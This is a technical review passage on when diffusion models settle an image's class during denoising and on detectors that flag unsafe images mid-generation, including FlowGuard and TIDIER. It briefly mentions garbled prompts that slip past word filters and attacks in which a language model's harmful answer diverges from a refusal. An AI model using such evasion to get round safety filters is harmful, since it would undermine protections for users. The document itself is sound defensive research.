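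Four numbers define the model. Each level has $v$ possible symbols. Each symbol has $m$ alternative expansions, which are strings of $s$ symbols one level down. The expansion rules are drawn at random once and then stay fixed. After $L$ rounds of expansion, the label becomes $s^L$ visible symbols. No two symbols share an expansion, so anyone with the rules and a clean copy of the visible symbols can work back to the label.

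In the main simulations, $v=32$, $m=8$, $s=2$ and $L=10$, which gives $2^{10} = 1,024$ visible symbols. Two neighbouring symbols could form 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs, but the rules produce only 32 × 8 = 256 of them. This fraction of legal strings, $f = 1/4$, matters a great deal because a noisy pair that no rule produces must contain at least one wrong symbol, and the rest of the data may show which.

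### The best possible denoiser

An algorithm called belief propagation can compute the ideal denoiser exactly for this kind of data. It first gives each visible symbol a probability for each of its 32 possible values, based on that symbol's noisy reading. It then works up the tree until the top has a probability for every class. At each step, for each possible value of a parent, it multiplies the children's probabilities within each of the eight legal expansions and adds the eight products. A second pass, down the tree, computes what the rest of the tree implies about each symbol. Multiplying the results of the two passes at a node and rescaling gives the exact probability of each value there, given the noisy data.

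Sampling a class from these probabilities, then its parts, then their details, gives the same result as running a perfect diffusion model from that noise level. Belief propagation is given the grammar's rules, but a real network has to learn them. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) shows that the number of examples needed to learn such a grammar grows only polynomially with the size of the data, so the comparison may still hold for trained models.

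### Why the class vanishes at a threshold

To see what noise does to the class, Sclocchi and colleagues simplified the noise. Suppose a share $q$ of the belief about each visible symbol is spread evenly over all $v$ values and the rest stays on the true value. The true value then has probability $p = 1 - q + q/v$. The parent then compares two weights. One is the weight $c = p^s$ on the correct string. The other is the weight $g = f(1-c)$ on wrong strings that happen to be legal, since the parent can rule out the illegal ones. Averaged over the random rules, the probability that the parent gives to its own true value is

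$$p' = \frac{c + r g}{c + g}$$

Here $r = (m-1)/(mv-1)$ is the small share of the legal wrong strings that are alternative expansions of the right parent.

The same formula then applies to the grandparent, and so on to the top. With the values above, two slightly different starting points lead to opposite outcomes:

| Levels above the visible symbols | Probability of true value, 67% noise | Probability of true value, 77% noise |
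|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| 10 (the class) | 0.97 | 0.03 |

An unstable fixed point lies between these starting points at $p \approx 0.29$, or about 73% noise, where the probability stays the same from level to level. If the probability starts above this value, it rises with each level, and if it starts below, it falls to chance (1 in 32). More levels give the probability more steps to rise or fall, so the transition gets sharper, and in an infinitely deep tree it becomes a true phase transition.

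The product $sf$ determines whether there is a threshold. When the visible symbols are nearly certain, an error probability $\delta$ becomes roughly $sf\delta$ one level up, because any of $s$ symbols may be wrong but only a fraction $f$ of the wrong strings are legal and go unnoticed. In the example $sf = 0.5$, so the error roughly halves at each level. If $sf$ exceeds 1, errors grow on the way up, and in a very deep tree even slight noise destroys the information about the class.

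Details have no such threshold. Each visible symbol has its own noisy reading, whose reliability declines linearly as noise increases, with no stack of levels to amplify the decline. Beyond the threshold, the noisy data therefore still carries information about the original's details after information about its class is gone. At 77% noise, the class is down to chance, but the reading of a single symbol still gives its original value a probability of 0.25, eight times chance.

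Taken literally, the model implies that a difference between harmful and benign content has a sharp threshold only if it lies near the top of the tree, where its effects spread over the whole picture. If a real gun and a toy gun differ in one expansion near the bottom, that difference fades without a threshold.

### Noising and denoising photographs

Real photographs have no known tree, so Sclocchi and colleagues tested the prediction with a "forward-backward experiment". They added noise to a photograph up to step $t$ of 1,000, then used a diffusion model to remove it. The model produced 256×256 pictures without a class label to guide it. They did this at many values of $t$ for 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 classes.

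They compared each new picture with the old one by running both through ConvNeXt, an image classifier, and measuring the cosine similarity of their activations at every layer. With little noise, the activations changed first in the early layers and hardly at all in the output layer, so local details had changed while the class stayed the same. Near step 500, similarity at the output layer dropped sharply because the class had changed. Past that point the order of the layers reversed, and the early layers, which respond to local features, were the most similar. Three versions of ResNet, another classifier, gave the same pattern.

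The surviving details are easy to recognise in the published examples. A leopard becomes a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears. With a different amount of noise, it becomes a butterfly with the leopard's colours and black spots. A car becomes a sofa with armrests shaped like the car's headlights.

This reversal does not happen every time a classifier's answer changes from one class to another. The researchers trained a network to tell apart two round clouds of points in 1,024 dimensions, data with two classes but no hierarchy. The class again changed fairly abruptly, at about 60% of the noising steps, but all the layers changed together and their order never reversed. The reversal is therefore decent evidence that photographs have something like a hierarchy of parts, though it doesn't prove that the hierarchy is a tree.

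The result fits poorly with a simple coarse-to-fine account, in which the class "leopard" would be decided before anything about spots. It means that during generation, at a noise level just above the threshold, the class is still undecided but certain details are already more likely than others. If harmful scenes behave like ImageNet classes, which the experiment did not test, a rope could become likely before it is decided whether the picture shows a rescue or a lynching. A detector that flagged the image at that stage would be responding to the rope. Someone who tried to remove the lynching by adding noise past the threshold and denoising again might still get a rope in the new picture.

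In a follow-up, Sclocchi and colleagues studied which parts of the data change together. In the random hierarchy model, replacing one symbol high in the tree replaces the whole block of visible symbols below it. These blocks are largest near the threshold, where symbols higher in the tree start to change, and smaller on either side. In an infinitely deep tree, they grow without limit as the noise approaches the threshold. In simulations with the same $v$, $m$ and $s$, the blocks were largest at 74% noise, close to the 73% given by the formula above.

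The photograph experiment generated 128 new versions of each of 344 pictures. It divided each picture into a 7×7 grid and used CLIP activations to describe each cell. The changing patches were largest after 60% to 70% of the noising steps, and a diffusion model for text showed a similar peak. The earlier study put the class change nearer to 50%. The two studies used different diffusion models, and the same step number can correspond to different amounts of noise, so I would not give the difference much weight.

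Neither study refutes the spectral account, since the hierarchies of meaning and of frequency are complementary. In a close-up, even a low-level feature such as an eye can fill half the image and consist mostly of low spatial frequencies.

### The critical-window theorem

Other models do not use a grammar. In 2023, Raya and Ambrogioni described generation as starting from a balanced state that becomes unstable at a certain noise level, after which the sample must fall to one side or another, a process physicists call symmetry breaking. For data made of two Gaussian clouds, Biroli and colleagues calculated the "speciation time" at which a sample commits to one cloud. As a rule of thumb for real data, they suggested looking for the time at which noise obscures the direction of greatest variation.

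Both results relied on special forms of data. *Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024) proved bounds for a broader family, and *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) gave a much shorter proof that needs no assumption about the form of the data. The proof covers any generator that reverses a step-by-step loss of information, provided each degraded version depends only on the one before. This includes diffusion and also word-by-word writing, which reverses the repeated deletion of the last word.

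The theorem uses three groups of possible outputs. In this example, the inner group is pictures of a hand with a real gun, the outer group is pictures of a hand with either a real or a toy gun, and the third group is everything else the model can draw. We add noise to a picture from the inner group up to time $t$, then denoise it with the full model. The theorem concerns the values of $t$ for which the result looks like a random member of the outer group.

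The noise has to be strong enough to hide the difference between inner and outer, and weak enough to preserve the difference between outer and rest. With a tolerance $\epsilon$, and a subscript $t$ for distributions after noise, this gives two times:

$$T_{\text{end}} = \inf\{t : D_{TV}(p_t^{\text{inner}}, p_t^{\text{outer}}) \le \epsilon\}$$

$$T_{\text{start}} = \sup\{t : D_{TV}(p_t^{\text{outer}}, p_t^{\text{rest}}) \ge 1-\epsilon^2\}$$

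The names follow the direction of generation, where noise decreases. By $T_{\text{start}}$ the model has settled on a hand with some sort of gun, and until $T_{\text{end}}$ it has not begun to choose which sort. If $t$ lies between the two, the distribution of results is close to the outer group:

$$D_{TV}(\text{result}, p^{\text{outer}}) \le \epsilon\left(1 + \frac{\max(1,W)}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

$W$ is the probability of the rest divided by the probability of the outer group. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $W = 1$, the bound is 0.17.

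The proof compares three ways to make a picture. The first, which the bound concerns, starts from a noisy inner picture and uses the full model. The second uses the same model but starts from a noisy outer picture. At these noise levels the two starting points differ by at most $\epsilon$, and by the data-processing inequality, denoising both with the same model cannot increase the difference. The third also starts from a noisy outer picture but uses a model of the outer group alone, which would turn noisy outer pictures back into outer pictures exactly. The full model departs from this one only when it denoises a noisy outer picture as if it came from the rest. This is rare because outer and rest still hardly overlap, and it contributes the term with $W$. Adding the two differences gives the bound.

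$T_{\text{end}}$ can be larger than $T_{\text{start}}$, and then no suitable $t$ exists and the theorem is vacuous. The bound also becomes too loose when the outer group is rare. If that group makes up 1% of what the model draws, $W$ is 99 and the bound at $\epsilon = 0.1$ is about 7, which is useless for a distance that cannot exceed 1. Bringing the bound back to 0.17 would require an $\epsilon$ of about 0.0024.

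The redrawn picture is a random member of the outer group, so the theorem does not give a method for selectively editing out the gun. If half of that group shows real guns, so will half of the results. The theorem also guarantees only that the kind of picture will be preserved, not this particular hand or the room behind it.

### Safe and unsafe as classes

Li and colleagues leave the choice of groups open and give {unsafe, safe} as one possibility, with attacks on language models in mind. In their model of such an attack, harmful and safe answers diverge within the first few words because safe answers start with a refusal.

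With two such classes, the *critical window* is the part of generation between the noise level at which a sample could still become either and the level at which the classes barely overlap. Both ends are defined by total variation distance, which also sets the error rate of the best possible detector. This error rate limits how often the class can still change. Suppose the best detector gives a noisy sample probability $\pi$ of belonging to the likelier class, so it is wrong with probability $1-\pi$. If an ideal sampler denoises the sample afresh, the new class differs from the original with probability $2\pi(1-\pi)$, at most twice the detector's error. So at a noise level where the best detector errs 10% of the time, at most 20% of fresh runs can change the class.

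A developer who catches a harmful sample with high confidence therefore can't expect to fix it by rerunning the rest of the generation with different random numbers. Going back to a higher noise level would reopen the decision, along with whatever the model decides later. This argument covers only the unmodified sampler, so an edit that changes the model or pushes the sample in a chosen direction could still work.

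### A worked example with two Gaussian clouds

For two equally common classes, each a round Gaussian cloud with a standard deviation of 1, Li and colleagues give the window in closed form. The centres are at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, so $\|\mu\|$ is half the distance between them. Noise shrinks the original signal by a factor of $e^{-t}$ (in the earlier notation, $\bar\alpha_t = e^{-2t}$). The window then lies between

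$$T_{\text{before}} = \ln\|\mu\| + \ln 2 + \ln\frac1\epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad T_{\text{after}} = \ln\|\mu\| - \ln\ln\frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}$$

At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the terms that follow $\ln\|\mu\|$ come to +3.0 and −1.4.

| | $\|\mu\| = 1000$ | $\|\mu\| = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Class still open above | $t \approx 9.9$ | $t \approx 4.6$ |
| Class practically settled below | $t \approx 5.5$ | $t \approx 0.2$ |

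(The paper's own proof supports a slightly narrower window, with lower ends of 6.2 and 0.9.)

Generation runs from large $t$ to small, so the model determines the larger difference first and finishes before it starts on the smaller one. At $t = 5$, the best detector would almost never be wrong about the clouds with $\|\mu\| = 1000$, but would be right only 51% of the time about those with $\|\mu\| = 5$. The window has the same width in both cases, regardless of the number of dimensions. Its position shifts with the logarithm of the distance, so a difference 200 times as large moves the window by only 5.3.

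Each column describes a separate model with exactly two classes. The two cases can be joined only as an illustration, as a single process that first settles whether an image shows a battlefield or a bicycle and then whether a gun is real or a toy. The models also treat each class as a round cloud of points, but classes of real images don't have that shape.

Li and Chen simulated a very simple hierarchy of four Gaussian clusters on a line, at −15,100, −14,900, 14,900 and 15,100, which form two close pairs far apart. They noised and denoised points from the cluster at −14,900, and the results matched their formulas' predictions. With equal class sizes and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formulas predict that points noised up to $t \approx 2.6$ return to their own cluster, points noised to between 7.6 and 8.2 land in either cluster of the pair, and points noised beyond 12.6 can end up in any of the four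 clusters.

Their bounds for Gaussian mixtures also suggest that the critical window for a class as mixed as "unsafe" may be too wide to be useful. The noise needed to make two groups indistinguishable depends on the *largest* distance between their members, while the noise at which they begin to overlap depends on the *smallest*. If some unsafe pictures are as far from their benign counterparts as the clouds in the first column and others are as close as those in the second, the bounds for the whole category run from roughly $t = 0$ to $t = 10$. The theory gives much more reason to expect narrow windows for particular kinds of harm.

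### When the sampler's hierarchy differs from that of the data

The order in which a model decides features depends partly on the noising process. Li and colleagues prove that two samplers share the same hierarchy if they use the same noising process and nearly the same sub-populations. If the noising processes differ, the hierarchies can fail to match at all. In their example, each output is a list of attributes, and the noising process hides the attributes one at a time in a fixed order. Generation then reveals them in the reverse order. A sampler could therefore be built to decide harmfulness last, even if harmfulness were the broadest distinction in the data. Falck and colleagues' EqualSNR model, which generates coarse and fine waves together, shows that the order of frequencies also depends on the noising process.

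Ordinary diffusion noise shrinks all distances at the same rate. Gaussian clusters in random positions are all about equally far apart, so this noise leaves few separate decisions, however many dimensions there are. A model that writes word by word can have a new decision at every word. Li and colleagues therefore speculate that word-by-word models may learn more complex hierarchies of features than diffusion models.

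The researchers tested the word-by-word case on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model. The model had to complete five sentences by choosing one of two words in each, such as "pirate" or "ninja". They then cut its answers off at different points and had it finish them again. The probability of reproducing the original answers jumped at the words where the theory predicted the decisions would occur. The test conditions favored the theory, because the prompt forced the answers into a rigid format to make the total variation distances computable.

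Next-scale image models would also fit the framework if discarding the finest remaining grid counts as the noising step. Decisions would then occur at particular grids, and their order could differ between models with different grids.

### How far the assumptions hold

The theorem assumes that the classes barely overlap before noise is added. Li and Chen point out that many image features are continuous. An orange car is closer to a red or yellow one than to a purple one, so it should take less noise to turn it red than purple, and their theorems don't capture this. Violence and nudity also come in degrees. When the line between safe and unsafe divides a continuum, the classes touch at the border, and a condition such as $D_{TV} \ge 1-\epsilon^2$ may fail even for clean images.

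Real models also have these windows, but they are less clearly defined than in the formulas. Li and Chen generated 250 pictures of a car in an empty street with Stable Diffusion 2.1, noised and denoised them, and used CLIP to detect what had changed. The share of pictures that kept their type of background fell by 25 percentage points between steps 480 and 490 of 500, and agreement on the car's size fell by 15 points between steps 470 and 490. The intensity of the car's colour changed less abruptly, between steps 450 and 470. In 200 portraits of laboratory technicians, agreement on gender fell from over 80% to about 50% between steps 80 and 84 of 100. Gender is more relevant here than the car's colour because it is a social attribute that the prompt left open.

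Measuring a window in a trained model is difficult. *Measuring Semantic Information Production in Generative Diffusion Models* (2025) noted that the field still had no practical method for complex data and proposed one based on information theory. *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (2026) compares methods that need little computation with methods that need much more, using CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The choice between vehicle and animal was settled at about twice the noise level at which the choice of animal was settled. The methods that needed little computation put the decisions in the right order, but only restarting generation many times and counting the outcomes gave the right times. Interventions can also locate a window. In *The Geometry of Phase Transitions in Generative Dynamics via Projection Caustics* (2026), changes made between steps 200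 and 110 altered a picture dramatically, while changes between steps 400 and 250 did much less. That comparison was made by eye, so it is suggestive at best.

The theory also assumes an ideal sampler. Li and colleagues avoid part of this problem by applying the theorem to whatever distribution the model produces. The sampler's steps must still be consistent with one another, which a trained network achieves only approximately. The steps must also be random for a decision to happen during generation. *Weighted Adjoint Matching* (2026) illustrates this with a model that has two possible outcomes. A sampler that adds enough fresh noise along the way has a clear decision window, but with a deterministic sampler the starting noise fixes the outcome. Forward-backward experiments still work with deterministic samplers because the experimenter supplies new noise.

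The assumption that matters most in practice is the absence of a text prompt. The random hierarchy model and the ImageNet experiment both concern unguided models. *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models* (2026) tests the effect of guidance at different times in DiT-XL, an image model that takes a class label. Supplying the label only between times 0.2 and 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1, was enough to produce a recognisable golden retriever. Supplying it only outside that interval gave a much worse match, although textures could still look plausible. Supplying it for just a tenth of the process worked best around 0.4. So the label seems to have most of its effect during the same period in which the class would be decided without guidance.

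In the theorem's terms, a prompt replaces the distribution of everything the model can draw with the distribution of what it draws for that prompt, and only the differences that remain among those images can have a window. The prompt "A crowd, a man and a rope" leaves open whether the scene is a rescue or a lynching, so the model has to settle that during generation. If a user asks for a lynching outright and the model complies every time, the harm is settled before the first step, and only details such as the faces and the weather are still undecided.

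## Detecting unsafe content in partly denoised images

Even when the prompt already determines that an image will be harmful, the image starts out as random noise. To stop generation early, a service needs a detector that works on unfinished images. Two recent detectors do this fairly well within the first 20 of 50 denoising steps. A third system, built for hateful images, distinguishes them poorly from harmless ones until close to the end.

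### What there is to inspect

At every step, the denoising network receives the noisy sample $x_t$, the step number and the prompt, and predicts the noise $\hat\eta$ in the sample. A detector can use the sample, the predicted noise, or the estimate of the finished image that follows from the two:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\eta}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

This is the mixing formula from training, solved for the clean image. In Stable Diffusion all three are compressed codes, so you have to decode the sample or the estimate to see it as a picture. A decoded estimate looks smooth and blurry, while a decoded noisy sample looks like a picture under heavy grain. The grain lasts a long time. If the clean code has a variance of 1, then on Stable Diffusion's usual schedule with 50 evenly spaced steps, noise makes up about 84% of the sample's variance after step 20, 25% after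 step 40 and 8% after step 46.

### Reading the predicted noise

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing It Before It Happens*, trained a small neural network on the noise that Stable Diffusion 1.5 predicts at step 5 of 50. They call the method In-Generation Detection. Their training set had 1,400 unsafe prompts from I2P, 200 under each of its seven headings, and 1,400 captions from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They tested on 647 other I2P prompts and as many COCO captions, and compared ten steps:

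| Step | Accuracy | AUROC | COCO captions flagged when 95% of unsafe prompts are caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.0% | 0.955 | 26% |
| 10 | 84.5% | 0.921 | 35% |
| 15 | 80.8% | 0.883 | 54% |
| 20 | 83.6% | 0.912 | 42% |
| 25 | 84.0% | 0.917 | 42% |
| 30 | 85.0% | 0.930 | 36% |
| 35 | 87.6% | 0.946 | 30% |
| 40 | 88.2% | 0.953 | 26% |
| 45 | 89.8% | 0.959 | 25% |
| 50 | 90.3% | 0.962 | 21% |

An AUROC of 0.955 is impressive for a sample that is almost all noise, but the classifier would still flag too many harmless requests to be a good filter. If 100 of 10,000 requests were unsafe, the threshold that catches 95 of them would also flag about 2,600 harmless ones. Accuracy is also sensitive to the threshold. A version of the classifier with three layers instead of five had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.965, but an accuracy of 50%, because it ranked the prompts well but had its threshold in the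 wrong place.

Accuracy drops by ten points between steps 5 and 15 and then recovers. With nearly 1,300 test prompts, the sampling error is about one point, so the dip is probably real. The best possible detector would not get worse as generation goes on, so the dip must come from this classifier, or from giving it the predicted noise alone.

The classifier depends on more than a prompt's surface wording. Its AUROC was about 0.98 on unsafe prompts disguised with garbled text that slips past word filters, although it saw no such prompts in training. When Yang and colleagues plotted one set of disguised prompts next to plain ones, the two formed separate clusters in the text encoder's output but overlapped in the predicted noise. Other plots suggest that much of the signal is topic. The predicted noise for bicycles formed a cluster apart from nudity, but bicycles, boats and trains also formed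 clusters apart from one another.

A bigger problem is that the study labelled every I2P prompt unsafe, whatever the resulting image showed. Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, ran the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5 on an I2P test set of the same size and composition. Their detectors flagged 41% of the images, from 33% for illegal activity to 54% for shocking content. If that is about right, a perfect detector of harmful *images* would pass the other 59%, and under the prompt labels each of those would count as a mistake. Even if it made no errors on COCO, its measured accuracy would be (41% + 100%)/2, or about 70%.

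In-Generation Detection scores 91%, which is 20 points above the ceiling for detection from visible harm alone, so it must also be using something else, perhaps the topic, the artistic style or the prompt itself. The exact ceiling depends on how strict Han and Lee's detectors were, but they would have had to miss a great many harmful images to explain the gap.

### Reading a rough preview

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), a different group despite the shared surname, avoid this problem in *FLOWGUARD* by labelling each run according to its finished image. They ran about 4,000 prompts through image generators from several families. A large vision-language model labelled the training images, and people labelled the test images. Safe and unsafe images came from the same pool of prompts, many in the ornate style of AI art prompts, so the benign examples are harder than COCO captions.

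The nine generators in the study store their samples in codes of different shapes, so the detector, FlowGuard, works on pictures instead. Each generator gets its own decoder, which computes every pixel as a weighted sum of the numbers in the code plus a constant:

$$\hat x_t = W z_t + b$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy code. This decoder has between 12 and about 310,000 parameters, whereas the normal decoder is a deep network. Around 100 examples were enough to fit a usable version. Its 128×128 previews have soft edges and wrong colours, but the main shapes are recognisable.

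A Fourier low-pass filter then removes the preview's fine detail, which is mostly noise at this stage. An image classifier checks the filtered preview for unsafe content.

Training moves from clean to noisy previews in four stages. The first stage uses steps 30 to 49, and the last uses steps 20 to 30. Every preview has the label of the finished image, so the classifier learns to predict that label whether or not the harm is already visible.

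At step 20, the results were as follows:

| Generator | Labelled examples in training? | Accuracy | Unsafe images caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt | Yes | 87% | 94% |
| FLUX.1 | Yes | 91% | 92% |
| FLUX.2 | Yes | 87% | 90% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Yes | 86% | 89% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Yes | 90% | 88% |
| SDXL | No | 74% | 66% |
| Qwen-Image | No | 83% | 87% |
| Z-Image | No | 89% | 85% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | No | 80% | 65% |

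For the last four generators, the researchers fitted only the decoder, using unlabelled samples. FlowGuard missed about a third of the unsafe images from SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, so one can't simply reuse the detector on a new generator.

The average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, rose steadily from 0.75 at the noisiest step tested to 0.95 at the end. A version trained at fixed noise levels, without the gradual schedule, peaked at 0.78 around steps 20 to 25, where the noise matched its training. Its score fell to 0.67 by step 49, when the picture was almost finished. Results from that version alone could wrongly suggest that harm is easiest to detect halfway through generation.

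Removing the filter made the detector worse throughout the run and less stable in the early steps, though the paper shows this only as curves. A filter that kept a band of frequencies twice as wide did better than the stricter one, reaching about 94% accuracy at the final step. Like pixel averaging, the filter probably helps by making the task easier to learn. The wider band's advantage suggests that some useful evidence lies at frequencies above the very lowest.

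Han and Lee built their detector to supply a quick safety score every few steps to a small controller, which they trained with reinforcement learning to steer a run away from unsafe images. They decoded the clean estimate $\hat x_0$, scored it with NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation service, and combined the scores. They then trained a small network, the *latent safety probe*, to predict the combined score directly from the undecoded estimate. Unlike the linear probes described earlier, this network is nonlinear.

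The probe's AUROC of 0.96 measures how well it agrees with the score it was trained to copy, pooled over all steps, not how early anyone could predict that the finished image will be harmful. Han and Lee also compared the CLIP features of each decoded estimate with those of the finished image, which is more useful here. The similarity rose steadily, passing 0.90 by step 35 and 0.95 by step 40. Most of what CLIP captures is therefore in place well before the end, though a detail as small as an orange tip on a gun barrel could easily be missing from an estimate with a similarity of 0.95.

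### Hateful scenes near the end of denoising

*TIDIER* (Kaippilly Mana, Pawar et al., 2026) reports a much later separation. It covers hateful images, in which the harm often comes from a combination of elements. One example is a prompt describing a crowd near ropes and a tree, which contains no slurs but tends to make diffusion models draw a lynching.

Their system, TIDIER, relies on a hand-checked graph of 49 concepts, mostly groups that are targets of hate. The graph links each concept to slurs, stereotypes and a neutral way of referring to the group. For 34 of the concepts, the researchers generated images with SDXL and averaged their CLIP vectors into a *prototype*. The other 15 have only text vectors. To check a run, TIDIER decodes the noisy sample, computes its CLIP vector and takes the difference between two scores:

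$$m(t) = s_{\text{hate}}(t) - s_{\text{safe}}(t)$$

TIDIER's safe score is the highest similarity to any safe-context prototype. Its hate score combines the similarity to the closest hateful prototype with evidence from the graph and from a version of the prompt that TIDIER has cleaned up. TIDIER intervenes if the hate score or the difference between the two scores passes a threshold. It does not train a classifier on noisy images.

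The test set had 400 explicitly hateful or otherwise harmful prompts, 400 whose harm is implicit or lies in a combination, and 200 safe-context prompts. The last group includes harmless mentions of the same identities, so it should be a hard test. A figure in the paper shows harmful and safe prompts poorly separated early on and distinguishable only near the end. The appendix gives numbers for the last part of the run:

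| Step of the check | Harmful cases detected | Successful repairs | Change to the image (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 69% | 49% | 0.17 |
| 42 | 80% | 64% | 0.21 |
| 44 | 88% | 76% | 0.24 |
| 46 | 93% | 79% | 0.25 |
| 47 | 94% | 80% | 0.28 |
| 48 | 95% | 74% | 0.35 |

LPIPS estimates how different two images look to a person, with lower scores meaning they look more alike. The researchers recommend checking at step 46 or 47, when detection is nearly at its best and the repair still works. Separation begins earlier, since TIDIER already catches 69% of harmful cases at step 40, the first step in the table.

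The table also reports detection at a fixed threshold, without the false alarms at each step, which can make harmful and safe runs seem to separate later than they do. Suppose harmful runs score 0.4 and safe ones 0.05 at step 40, rising to 0.8 and 0.1 by step 48. A threshold of 0.5 would catch nothing at step 40, although the AUROC there would be a perfect 1. The figure suggests that the early overlap is partly real, but the detection rates alone don't show how large it is.

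When the check at step 46 detects harm, TIDIER returns the sample to step 18 and continues with a repaired prompt. This lowered the average harm score from 0.86 to 0.62. Blending in a small amount of a neutral reference image lowered it to 0.33. Restricting the blend to the parts most closely tied to the hateful concept lowered it to 0.31 and changed the image less. Repeating the correction lowered it to 0.24. The full repair worked better on explicit prompts (0.90 to 0.20) than on implicit ones (0.82 to 0.28).

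Restarting from step 10 reduced harm less than restarting from step 18. This is odd, because an earlier restart should let more of the image change. The paper calls the earlier restart unnecessarily destructive, which explains the damage to the image but not the smaller reduction in harm.

All these repair scores come from TIDIER's own measure, which the repair is designed to lower. The improvement is smaller when measured with LlavaGuard, which shares no components with TIDIER. With prompt repair alone, toxicity over the whole test set was 0.24 on SDXL and 0.16 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Adding the check and rewind lowered it to 0.21 and 0.10.

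### Why the studies disagree

Several things differ between the studies at once:

| Detector | Input | What counts as unsafe | Benign examples | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-Generation Detection | Predicted noise | Prompt comes from I2P | COCO captions | Trained classifier |
| FlowGuard | Decoded noisy sample | Finished image judged unsafe | Safe images from the same pool of prompts | Trained classifier |
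| Latent safety probe | Estimate of the clean image | High score from two other detectors | Images with low scores | Trained network |
| TIDIER | Decoded noisy sample, plus prompt evidence | Harmful prompt | Safe-context prompts | Similarity to prototypes |

Easy benign examples surely account for part of In-Generation Detection's success at step 5. I2P prompts and COCO captions differ in topic, wording and style as well as in harm. The detector doesn't rely on sentence structure alone, since it still had an AUROC of 0.948 on 500 toxic 4chan prompts selected to resemble COCO captions in syntax. But a text-only toxicity filter reached 0.9995 on the same prompts, so the harm was clear from the wording. FlowGuard's benign examples are harder, and it still gets most cases right at step 20. Easy examples therefore can't fully explain a gap of 20 steps or more between FlowGuard and TIDIER. Testing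 a single detector on both easy and hard benign examples at every step would directly measure how much their difficulty matters.

TIDIER's data offer little support for the idea that relational harm takes shape later, though the idea is plausible, since a detector may recognise a rope long before it can determine its purpose. The sweep over steps pools explicit and implicit prompts, and on finished images the two kinds have similar harm scores, 0.90 and 0.82. The visual part of the measure also has no representation of who does what to whom. It compares the entire preview with one average picture at a time, and relations enter only through the prompt and the graph. Hate was the easiest of the seven I2P categories for In-Generation Detection at step 5, with an AUROC of 0.997, but that result rests on 47 hateful prompts and on prompt labels, so it doesn't settle the matter either. Separate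 curves for TIDIER's explicit and implicit prompts would be a much better test.

The choice between predicted noise and a decoded preview might matter at step 5, but it can't explain the difference between FlowGuard and TIDIER, because both decode the noisy sample. FlowGuard does well at a step where noise makes up more than four fifths of the variance. TIDIER might still benefit from decoding the clean estimate instead, because CLIP was trained on ordinary pictures without this kind of noise.

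The best-supported explanation for why existing detectors do poorly on partly denoised images is that they were trained on clean ones. The FlowGuard study tested three of them, without retraining, on the same step-20 previews. Falconsai, an ordinary classifier of unsafe images, flagged every preview, while LlavaGuard flagged none of those from PixArt or FLUX.2. Across the nine generators, the three detectors were right between 35% and 62% of the time, compared with 74% to 91% for FlowGuard. FlowGuard's higher accuracy shows that the previews contained usable information that the detectors built for clean images missed.

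TIDIER's CLIP encoder has the same limitation. Its detection rate rises from 69% to 93% between steps 40 and 46, as the share of noise falls from about 25% to 8%. I suspect the separation appears late mostly because CLIP works poorly on noisier images. However, FlowGuard's results combine several kinds of harm, and nobody knows yet whether a trained detector could separate TIDIER's hateful prompts from its safe-context ones at step 20.

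### Prompt leakage

A detector that works at step 5 may be responding to the prompt instead of the image. This is *prompt leakage*, and it follows from how the denoising network works. An ideal network's estimate of the clean image is the average of all the images that fit both the noisy sample and the prompt $c$:

$$\hat x_0 = \mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t, c]$$

When $x_t$ is almost pure noise, it rules out few clean images, so the average over the remaining candidates is close to $\mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid c]$, which depends only on the prompt. The predicted noise is a combination of $x_t$ and this average. A classifier that receives the predicted noise at step 5 therefore gets the prompt's content as a blurry average image.

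In-Generation Detection presents it as an advantage that the predicted noise reflects what the prompt is meant to produce. This is a reasonable argument for a filter, since the network's interpretation of a garbled prompt may be a better guide than the text. But the predicted noise is poor evidence about when an image becomes harmful, because the same information was available before generation began.

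The latent safety probe has the same weakness, since its input also depends directly on the prompt. FlowGuard receives only the noisy sample, so the prompt can affect it only through what earlier steps have drawn. Its labels come from finished images, but a prompt that usually produces gore is still a good predictor of gore, so FlowGuard could score well partly by recognising such prompts from the sample.

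Leakage would also explain the dip in In-Generation Detection's results. The classifier might rely mainly on the prompt at step 5 and on the image at step 50, with neither signal very clear at step 15. The 2,800 training examples may instead have been too few for the middle steps. The accuracy figures fit both explanations.

A useful baseline would be an ordinary text classifier trained on the same 2,800 prompts and tested on the same 1,294. The text filters in the study were trained for other tasks, so their weaker results don't show how well a classifier could detect unsafe content from the wording alone. If the new classifier also reached an AUROC of 0.955, the result at step 5 would not be evidence that anything harmful had formed in the image.

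A study could test whether a detector responds to the image or only to the prompt by holding the prompt fixed. It could choose a prompt that sometimes gives a harmful image and sometimes a harmless one, and run it 100 times with different starting noise. If 20 of the finished images were harmful, the detector's scores at step 5 could be compared across 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one harmful and one harmless run. A detector that responds only to the prompt should have an AUROC of about 0.5 on these pairs, however well it does across prompts, because the prompt is the same in every run. I2P should supply plenty of suitable prompts.

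A second control would save the noisy sample from a harmful run and have the network predict its noise twice, once with the original prompt and once with a harmless or empty one. If the detector's classification changes, the detector depends on the prompt. Mismatched pairs of prompt and sample are unlike anything in its training data, so I would trust the fixed-prompt test more.

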